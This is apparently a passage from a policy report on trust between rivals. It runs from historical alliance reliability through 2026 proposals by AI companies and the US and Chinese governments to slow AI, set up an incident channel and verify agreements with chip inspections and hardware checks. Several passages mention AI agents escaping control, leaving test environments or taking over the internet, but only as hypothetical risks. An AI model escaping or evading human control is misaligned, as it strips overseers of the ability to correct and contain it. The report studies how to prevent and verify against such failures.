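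If Rathbun is right, the most distrustful governments may refuse to join institutions that could protect them, whereas many theorists expect distrustful states to build strong institutions for that protection. He relies largely on differences between Democrats and Republicans, but the parties also disagreed about how much the United States needed allies and how much power Congress should keep, and those disagreements could also explain his evidence. Hoffman's and Rathbun's arguments could both hold at different stages. Trusting politicians may be more willing to found an institution, and a guaranteed voice in it may make it easier for less trusting ones to stay.

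### How often allies keep their promises

Alliances provide the best numerical evidence on whether states keep promises when doing so is dangerous. Researchers find wars that triggered alliance obligations and record whether each ally kept its promise. Their estimates of how often allies do so vary greatly.

Early studies found that states honored their alliances about a quarter of the time, but they measured only whether an ally joined its partner's war. Some treaties require no more than neutrality, and others apply only to an attack by a particular enemy. A state that has promised to help its ally against Russia, for example, breaks no promise by staying out of the ally's war with Italy. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) compared what states did with what their treaties required, and found that they honored their commitments 74.5% of the time.

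Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended this approach to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), and the rate fell to 50%. The newest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), is that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that war triggered over two hundred years.

| Study | Period | Share of promises kept |
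|---|---|---|
| Early studies | from 1816 to 1965 | about 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to 1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816 to 2003 | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about 67% |

The drop from 74.5% to 50% comes mainly from the period after 1945. Figures in *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) for defence alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply that states kept about 36 of 59 promises before 1945 (61%), but only 6 of 43 afterwards (14%). Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but trace the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases. The data count each pair of allies separately, so a single war can trigger many promises under one large treaty.

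How often states appear to keep their alliance promises also depends on the coding rules. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a promise to defend an ally as kept only if the state enters the war, which means sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. By this standard, the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945. Storm disputes one of these cases. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States sent warships, escorted supply convoys and supplied missiles. Taiwan kept the islands, yet the data list the promise as broken. The treaty had committed the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" according to its constitutional processes. In another case, the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, the United States had promised to defend both sides and could not have kept one promise without breaking the other.

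A similar problem would arise with AI agreements. If a developer promised to "respond appropriately" to a rival's emergency and then lent engineers to that rival but did not pause its own training, one researcher might count the promise as kept and another as broken.

### Why the most reliable alliances are seldom tested

The rates are also misleading because the alliances that face wars are not a random sample. Attackers prefer victims whose allies are likely to stay away. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that states in unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets. A reliable alliance may never face a war, in which case it does not appear in the data.

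A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 80 strong alliances, whose members would keep their promises 95% of the time, and 20 weak ones, whose members would do so 30% of the time. The average across all 100 is 82%. If attackers challenge 5% of the strong alliances and half of the weak ones, 4 strong alliances and 10 weak ones are tested. On average, allies keep their promises in 3.8 of the strong alliances and 3 of the weak ones, so a researcher looking only at the tested alliances would report a rate of 6.8 out of 14, or 49%.

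This may partly explain the low rate after 1945. According to Storm, war tested 53% of the defence alliances that were active before then but only 19% of those active afterwards, and just 5 of the 19 American ones. NATO does not appear. Its members invoked its defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data cover only wars between states.

The selection problem can also distort comparisons between types of state. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies partly because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody tests their promises.

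Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises a study of which alliances deter attacks, based on alliances and disputes from 1816 to 2000. A state whose alliance required close military coordination in peacetime was 23% less likely to become a target than one whose alliance required little. Joint planning may make allies' help more likely, more effective or easier for an attacker to predict, but the study does not establish which explains the result. States that coordinate closely may also have been more committed to each other from the start.

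Leeds's later paper, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), examines which states break their promises. One of the strongest predictors is a change in a state's military strength, in either direction, since it signed the treaty. Either change can make the original bargain less attractive. The same may apply to AI developers, whose relative positions can change several times while an agreement is in force. They could agree to review the terms whenever one of them gains a large lead, so that the leading developer can renegotiate a bargain it no longer finds attractive instead of breaking it.

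### Whether past conduct shapes reputation

If broken promises have no effect on how others see a state, fear for its reputation will not keep it honest. The political scientist Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis pay little attention to an opponent's past conduct and look instead at whether it has the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to want to. In one of his cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded in 1958 that Western troops leave Berlin within six months, then let the deadline pass. When he renewed the threat in 1961, American and British officials took him more seriously because Soviet nuclear forces had grown.

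Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that a crisis is too late a point to look for the effects of reputation, because states with strong reputations are less likely to face a crisis at all, which is another form of the selection problem. Using data on many disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Their method covers far more cases than Press's, but it cannot show what leaders were thinking. States that back down may also attract challenges for reasons the data do not capture, such as weak leadership.

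Both sides in this dispute study a reputation for standing firm, which differs from a reputation for keeping promises because a state can be both stubborn and dishonest. The evidence that reputation matters is somewhat stronger for promises. Miller's *Shadow of the Past* studied the great powers before the First World War and found that states known as reliable could more easily find reliable allies and had more freedom within their alliances. Douglas Gibler found that states that had broken alliance promises formed fewer alliances afterwards, although *Previous commitments & future promises* describes cases in which other states overlooked a violation. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* explains that states can also protect themselves from an unreliable partner by spreading the risk over several allies.

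Observers draw different lessons from a broken promise depending on what they want. Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* challenges the common belief that if the United States abandoned one ally, it would lose the confidence of all the others. Allies who feared that a local conflict would grow into a larger war might be relieved by the abandonment. Similarly, if an AI developer broke a contract to deliver a model because it had found the model dangerous, its customers might trust it less while its partners in a safety agreement might trust it more.

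### What is different about AI

These cases involve governments, whereas private companies do much of frontier AI development. A company can merge, change owners or go bankrupt, and its government can forbid it to keep an agreement with foreigners. But companies are also subject to courts and regulators, so two American developers could ask their government to enforce a common limit. The United States and the Soviet Union had no higher authority that could enforce their agreements.

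AI also changes faster than Cold War weapons did. The INF negotiations began in 1981 and took six years, with a long interruption, but the missiles changed little in that time. Over six years, AI developers would replace their models many times, and a limit defined by the size of a training run could become obsolete before anyone signed it. Gorbachev and Reagan also had time to meet repeatedly, and inspectors had years to build a record of compliance.

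The greatest difference between inspecting missiles and inspecting AI models is that models are much easier to hide and copy. The main Soviet missile that the INF Treaty banned was about 16 metres long, and inspectors at the factory gate could check every vehicle large enough to carry one. The weights and code of an AI model fit on a few storage drives, and anyone with access can copy them exactly. Unlike destroying a missile, deleting a model in front of inspectors therefore proves very little, because there may be another copy elsewhere.

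A trained AI model, like a biological weapons programme, is easier to hide than missiles. The Soviet Union hid its programme in ordinary-looking laboratories, and a state or developer could hide a banned model in an ordinary data centre. Training a frontier model is harder to hide because it takes large amounts of chips and electricity. An agreement not to train such models would therefore be closer to the INF Treaty, while an agreement not to keep or use them would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention and would require far more trust.

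## Attempts at joint restraint by AI companies and governments in 2026

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. No company or government produced an agreement like the INF Treaty, which included missile counts, deadlines and inspections. But the year's proposals give some idea of what rivals will offer when they can check very little about each other.

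### The companies' calls for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way for developers to coordinate a pause, and OpenAI replied that governments must set the rules. The two companies' positions moved closer on September 12, when Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months.

The heads of three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

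Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists the three steps Amodei proposed:

1. AI companies take in outside evaluators, who check that the work is proceeding responsibly.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to bring authoritarian governments into a global effort.

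Under the first step, which is the most concrete, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

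| Company | What it offered | What it left to others | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-like access for outside evaluators, starting at once | Common standards and limits on pace, which need other companies and governments | Whether evaluators are in place and what they may publish |
| OpenAI | The same access, and no share sale in 2026 | A federal framework, which it welcomed but said it need not wait for | The same, and whether it sells shares |
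| SpaceXAI | Support for the essay | Everything else | Nothing yet |
| Google DeepMind | Support for the essay's direction | The details | Nothing yet |

Anthropic's unconditional offer concerns oversight, and a company can give evaluators desks and laptops while still training its next model as fast as it can. The slowdown depended on other companies, governments and, above all, China. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

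How much restraint this allows depends on the size of the lead and the degree of slowing. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese developers keep their pace. After a year the Americans have made six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is gone. If the Americans slow by only a tenth, the lead lasts five years. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers do not depend on American progress, but American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. If that is an important source of Chinese progress, slower American progress would slow Chinese developers too, and the lead would last longer.

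Amodei also ranked possible agreements between democracies and authoritarian states by feasibility. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves on their own, would be the hardest. He argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared the idea to Cold War limits on missiles.

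This ranking roughly follows how much trust each agreement needs. No government gains much by letting the public make biological weapons, so each can expect the others to keep to a ban out of self-interest. But a state that secretly exceeded a speed limit might gain a decisive lead. The comparison with missiles also understates the difficulty of a speed limit, since the parties would have to agree on a measure of progress and apply it to research inside each other's laboratories.

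Berkowitz noted at the time that the companies had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Without a common measure, nobody can say whether they have slowed since. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later in September is consistent with the call for restraint, but the company released a successor in November. The White House task force's year-end deadline for hiring outside safety auditors has made part of the September offer compulsory. A developer that admits auditors in late December may only be obeying the government. It would reveal more about itself by letting them in earlier or showing them more than required.

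### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics attacked the September proposals within hours. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

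Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, traces the distrust to several sources. Anthropic was warning that its product might destroy humanity while preparing to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Many businesses also prefer open models, which they can download and adapt, and most of the best ones come from China. These businesses feared that a slowdown would lead to restrictions on those models. The investor Gavin Baker, unlike some other critics who thought the companies were lying, was sure that Amodei was sincere, but pointed out that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

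The companies could partly answer Sacks, since Anthropic had made its offer on evaluators without waiting for anyone, and Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. But Sacks had asked them to slow down, and neither company promised to do that alone. Even an honest developer in a trust dilemma might not slow down first, so the lack of a promise does not show bad faith.

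A better test would be whether a leading company accepts rules that would make it lose its lead. For example, the limit on pace could apply only to the most capable models, letting smaller developers catch up. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would oppose such a rule, while one that mainly feared the technology might accept it, at least if it thought the limit would bind the smaller developers once they caught up.

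Sceptics also distrust the proposed evaluators. Anthropic has suggested METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, as a possible evaluator, but sceptics object that the two have many financial and personal ties. Safety organisations often employ former staff of the leading developers or accept free use of the developers' models for research.

A rival can learn much more from an evaluator's report if the evaluator is independent. Suppose a rival thinks a company is equally likely to be keeping or breaking an agreed limit, and that independent evaluators always clear a company that complies but mistakenly clear one cheat in ten. A clean report from them then raises the rival's estimate of compliance from 0.5 to 0.91. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the evaluators would cover up for the company, its estimate rises only to about 0.65. In the earlier example with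 a trust threshold of two thirds, the rival would cooperate in the first case but not in the second. One remedy would be to let competitors veto each other's evaluators, though they could abuse the veto to cause delay.

### What antitrust law lets rivals agree

Even if the four companies trusted each other, agreeing to slow down could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, whatever their purpose. A developer can decide on its own to delay a model by six months, but if it does so because three rivals have promised the same, a court may treat this as an agreement to restrict supply.

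Antitrust authorities have taken action against carmakers for agreeing on the pace of technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back something they consider dangerous rather than something that protects the public, but a good motive is an unreliable defence. When an American engineers' society argued that competitive bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings, the Supreme Court held in 1978 that Congress, not the courts, must decide whether competition was harmful.

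The law also affects what rivals may tell each other. Two developers can share a method for testing models, or warn each other about a security flaw, at fairly low legal risk. Exchanging release dates, prices or plans for future training runs is riskier, because competitors can use this information to coordinate against their customers. But plans for training runs are also what a developer most needs to know before it relies on a rival's restraint.

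A conditional promise such as "We will slow down if you do" is the natural offer in a trust dilemma, but it resembles an invitation to collude, which can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, for using a public call with analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. A chief executive who posts a similar offer about AI could argue that it concerns safety, not prices, but company lawyers would probably advise against relying on that argument.

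Developers have several ways around these limits, none of them ideal:

- They can jointly ask the government for binding rules. American courts protect joint lobbying even when the rules would hurt competitors. This is the safest course legally, and also the one most open to the charge of regulatory capture.
- They can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Such a letter does not stop private parties from suing.
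- They can register a joint research venture or a standards body under a 1984 law that Congress has since widened. This reduces the damages they might have to pay, but Congress wrote the law to encourage joint research and not joint restraint.
- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. That requires an administration that wants the agreement.

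The most direct reform would be an exemption passed by Congress. To answer the critics, it could cover safety tests, incident reports and limits on training, but not prices or customers. It could also expire after a few years and require the companies to publish their agreements. Amodei asked for coordination between companies "with the help of the US government", as the Associated Press put it, and an exemption might be one form of that help. Outside evaluators could also reduce the need for rivals to share sensitive information. They could review each company's training plans and tell the others only whether that company was within the limit.

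### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Amodei's condition about China made relations between the US and Chinese governments important to the companies too. Officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, with little visible result. The two sides discussed it again in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese negotiators in New York before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent wanted an emergency line and a common understanding of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

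Fear of an accident may have contributed to the incident channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points to a CNN story published two days before the New York talks. CNN reported that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding operation when a senior analyst found the error. Neither government has said that this led to the channel, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

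After the Washington summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the American account, a White House fact sheet. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese account.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which it said both sides had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
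| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Timing | Next meeting by November | Next round in November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The two accounts differ mainly in terminology. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A Chinese official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' narrower sense might conclude that the channel did not cover ordinary chatbots, including the one that misjudged the cargo ship. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a broader account than either text, saying that the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

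On November 10 Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue in a speech, reported in The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

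EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had publicly explained how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Chinese negotiators had apparently noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke with people close to the negotiators for its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The commentary proposed that the November talks settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. According to Huxiu, the two sides had also not agreed on who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security.

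Until the two governments settle these questions, the channel could create distrust as easily as reduce it. If the United States reported every case in which an agent left its test environment, and China reported only cases that did damage abroad, the Americans might send twenty alerts in a year and the Chinese two. American officials could then conclude that China was hiding accidents, and Chinese officials could conclude that American laboratories were reckless, even though both governments had followed their own rules.

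A shared threshold would still leave each government with reasons to stay silent. For example, a government might expect being wrongly blamed for an attack to do it ten times as much harm as admitting an embarrassing failure. If it considered only its own losses, it would send an alert only if it saw more than a 10% chance that the other side would notice the incident and blame it. It would report an agent that had broken into foreign hospitals, but not a model that had escaped control inside a closed laboratory, even if a warning could help the other country avoid the same failure. Alerts about visible incidents would therefore be weak evidence of trust. Reporting an accident that a rival would never have discovered would be stronger evidence, because the government would be accepting a vulnerability it could have avoided.

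### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. On November 24, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

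Accounts of what the leaders agreed also differ. Trump told NBC that both sides favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the following day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. In Xinhua's account, Xi said only that the two countries should coordinate more against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

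If Bessent is right, the agreement extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new principle would cover far more decisions, but "involved" is vague. An officer who approves two hundred AI-selected targets an hour is involved in every strike but has only eighteen seconds to consider each. A foreign government would also find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely confirmed it. Both militaries have their own reasons to want control of their weapons, so each can accept the principle without trusting the other to keep it.

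Trump and Xi also disagreed in public about rules for AI when they were in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the country ahead, so Xi's position doesn't necessarily mean that China is more willing to restrain itself. Trump believes that the United States is ahead, which gives him an interest in avoiding such rules.

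### Proposals for wider agreements

Britain and China have each suggested bringing in more countries. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Almost any government could endorse human control without changing what it does. Accepting independent checks would be more revealing, because a government would have to show outsiders something it might prefer to hide.

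Premier Li Qiang proposed China's project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2025. In September 2026 a foreign reporter, who described the organization as recently founded, asked China's foreign ministry whether the country was changing its position. The reporter said China had long favoured broad multilateral governance, while its new channel with Washington reflected the narrower American approach of warnings between particular parties. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

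The two approaches can coexist. A bilateral line is faster in an emergency, and two governments can agree on a definition more easily than a hundred. But a wider organisation could give smaller countries a voice in setting standards. Hoffman's work on international agreements suggests this would make them more willing to accept the organisation's decisions. It is unclear whether the United States would depend on an organisation founded by its main rival.

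### Trust, interest and fear

Calls for binding rules are weak evidence of trust between companies. Any company that prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race would welcome a law that forced both sides to hold back, even if it would cheat without one. OpenAI's June position that governments must set the rules is therefore a request for assurance, compatible with any level of trust in Anthropic, including none. The same applies to Amodei's appeal for government-backed limits.

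The September endorsements also required little sacrifice from the companies and came at a useful time for them. Berkowitz points out that the companies faced a hostile public, elections in 51 days and proposals in Congress much harsher than their own, so visible restraint may have been their best way to influence the rules. They would have written much the same posts whether they feared the technology or Congress. OpenAI's delay in selling shares is somewhat better evidence of concern about safety because it postponed a large source of money, though a company might also delay a sale for financial reasons.

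Under Keating and Ruzicka's test, the two governments would show trust by reducing their protections against each other, and they were not doing so. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, which would protect it from being cut off. Both policies also have commercial purposes, so they do not prove distrust, but they are not evidence that the summits had built trust over AI.

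Trump and Xi spoke warmly of each other. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). If the arrangement depends on the two leaders, it may not outlast their time in office. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the agreements on working-level contacts and military crisis communications as an attempt to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy can (quoted in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), likewise argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs.

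The consultant George Chen suggested to Ng that the governments could build mutual trust by starting with easier matters such as farm trade. Keeping a promise to buy soybeans may improve relations, but it shows little about how a country would treat a secret training run. A monthly test of the incident channel, with named staff on both sides and a record of each side's response times, would also be easy and more relevant to AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could agree to such a test there without agreeing on a definition of a serious incident.

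## Technical studies of how AI agreements could be verified

An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, but a limit on training would need checks that work even when a government or company has something to hide. Researchers have proposed many such checks since 2023, and in 2026 a few teams tested prototypes.

### What inspectors would check

An agreement might cap the computing power used to train a model, require safety tests before release, or ban wide deployment of a model that fails them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors would have much the same task in each case. They would need to find out which models, data and code a developer had used, and then run tests on them. The task comes down to four questions:

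1. Did the developer use its chips as it declared?
2. Did that declared use obey the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else on a large scale?
4. Does anyone have large numbers of chips that it has not declared?

A cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90% of three kinds of violation but only 30% of a fourth, the real detection rate would be close to 30%.

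Software is hard to inspect because it is easy to hide and copy, and inspectors can learn little from a model's files about how the developer trained it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore start from chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical. They don't start from electricity, which is also physical, because it has too many other uses.

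Inspectors can then check how a data centre used its computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can show that 7 million of them were used to answer customers' questions, at most 200,000 remain for anything else, so a banned training run that needs 5 million could not have happened there that month.

This method works only for large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even when it runs on far fewer. Limits on research would be even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can push the frontier, so inspectors could track both. But AI is likely to automate much of this research,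 which would leave fewer people to track.

Inspectors may be able to confirm that a model passed an agreed safety test, but the test may be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. They expected that five years of serious effort would make such rules verifiable. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected the same effort to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

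### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and arrived at six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if it worked fully, could answer all four questions without the other layers.

| Layer | What exists | What is still uncertain | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Versions from Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others | Whether they could withstand a hostile state | Suitable chips, and inspections for tampering |
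| Taps on the network between chips | Early prototypes | How to build the strongest taps and analyse what they record | Devices inside data centres |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Published methods for repeating parts of a training run | How precisely power use reveals what chips did | Devices inside data centres, and declared code and data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Long use in other fields | How many people would report | Regular private contact with staff |
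| Interviews with staff | Long use in other fields | How often interviews expose a lie | Staff, on agreed topics |
| National intelligence | Existing agencies | Whether other countries can confirm the findings | None from the inspected state |

The last three layers could begin with little preparation. Their strength depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

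In the first layer, a chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work with a secret key. The UK AI Security Institute has used such chip features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. But verification is much easier with a company that cooperates with a friendly government than with a rival state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. If existing chips proved too insecure, states might have to replace them, and four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

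Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. With sensors, inspectors would also use secure computers to repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and compare the results. If a tenth of the declared parts were false, a random sample of 22 would include at least one false part about 90% of the time. The sensors would show whether the chips did much more work than the developer declared. These methods are less precise than records from inside the chip, and they could require millions of devices.

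### Physical inspection as a substitute

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that governments could make up for immature verification technology by giving inspectors more access. Countries would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit, count the chips and enter them in a register. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether any chips were removed. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the moment they are made.

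Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could set up the register and the counts in less than a year, and joint monitoring of the exits in less than two. No new technology is necessary, but a government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most important buildings. The inspectors would also have to trace the millions of existing chips.

Counting chips does not show how they are being used. In an emergency, owners could switch them off, which is easy to confirm but very expensive. A less drastic method is to limit the network connecting the chips. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. During training, copies of a model must constantly exchange updates, while copies that answer users hardly need to communicate. The slow connections therefore allow ordinary use but make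 large training runs impractical, and inspectors never have to see any code.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small test system with two linked computers, each containing two Nvidia A100 chips. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the computers, roughly 100,000 times more than answering text questions, which sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images reached about 700 kilobytes per second, below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for loading.

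The result supports the basic idea, but a test on four older chips may not show how well the method would work in a data centre with 100,000 new ones. The test also used monitoring software that the inspected company would install and vouch for itself, so a rival would want stronger proof that the readings were genuine. The gap could also narrow if developers find ways to train models with much less communication.

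Another method checks where chips are. A chip replies to a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less puts the chip no more than 500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as a method that export authorities do not yet use but could introduce with existing technology. It suggests using export controls to test methods that international agreements might need later.

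Rules for inspectors would also need frequent revision. Uppsala University (2026) proposes an international inspectorate for AI and notes that chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow protocols from 1997, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

A small extra processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, could also help verify an agreement. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a processor that can report what the chip has done or stop it from doing something the parties have banned. The enclosure disables the chip if someone tries to open it.

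Some of the parts already exist, including open designs for security processors, but enclosures that could resist a well-funded state need more research. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a processor that engineers could add to existing chips, plus a year for production and installation. Installers would need brief physical access to each chip. Building secure features into the AI chip itself would take at least two years by their estimate, and perhaps three to five for a full version. These estimates date from late 2024 and assume that governments make a serious effort.

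Rivals would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to achieve this:

- Experts from both sides could examine an existing design. This is the quickest way, but they might miss a weakness that someone had built in deliberately.
- Both sides could create a new design together and justify every choice to each other.
- Each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would work only if the two gave the same output. Neither side would then need to trust the other's processor, although both would still have to trust the part that compares them.

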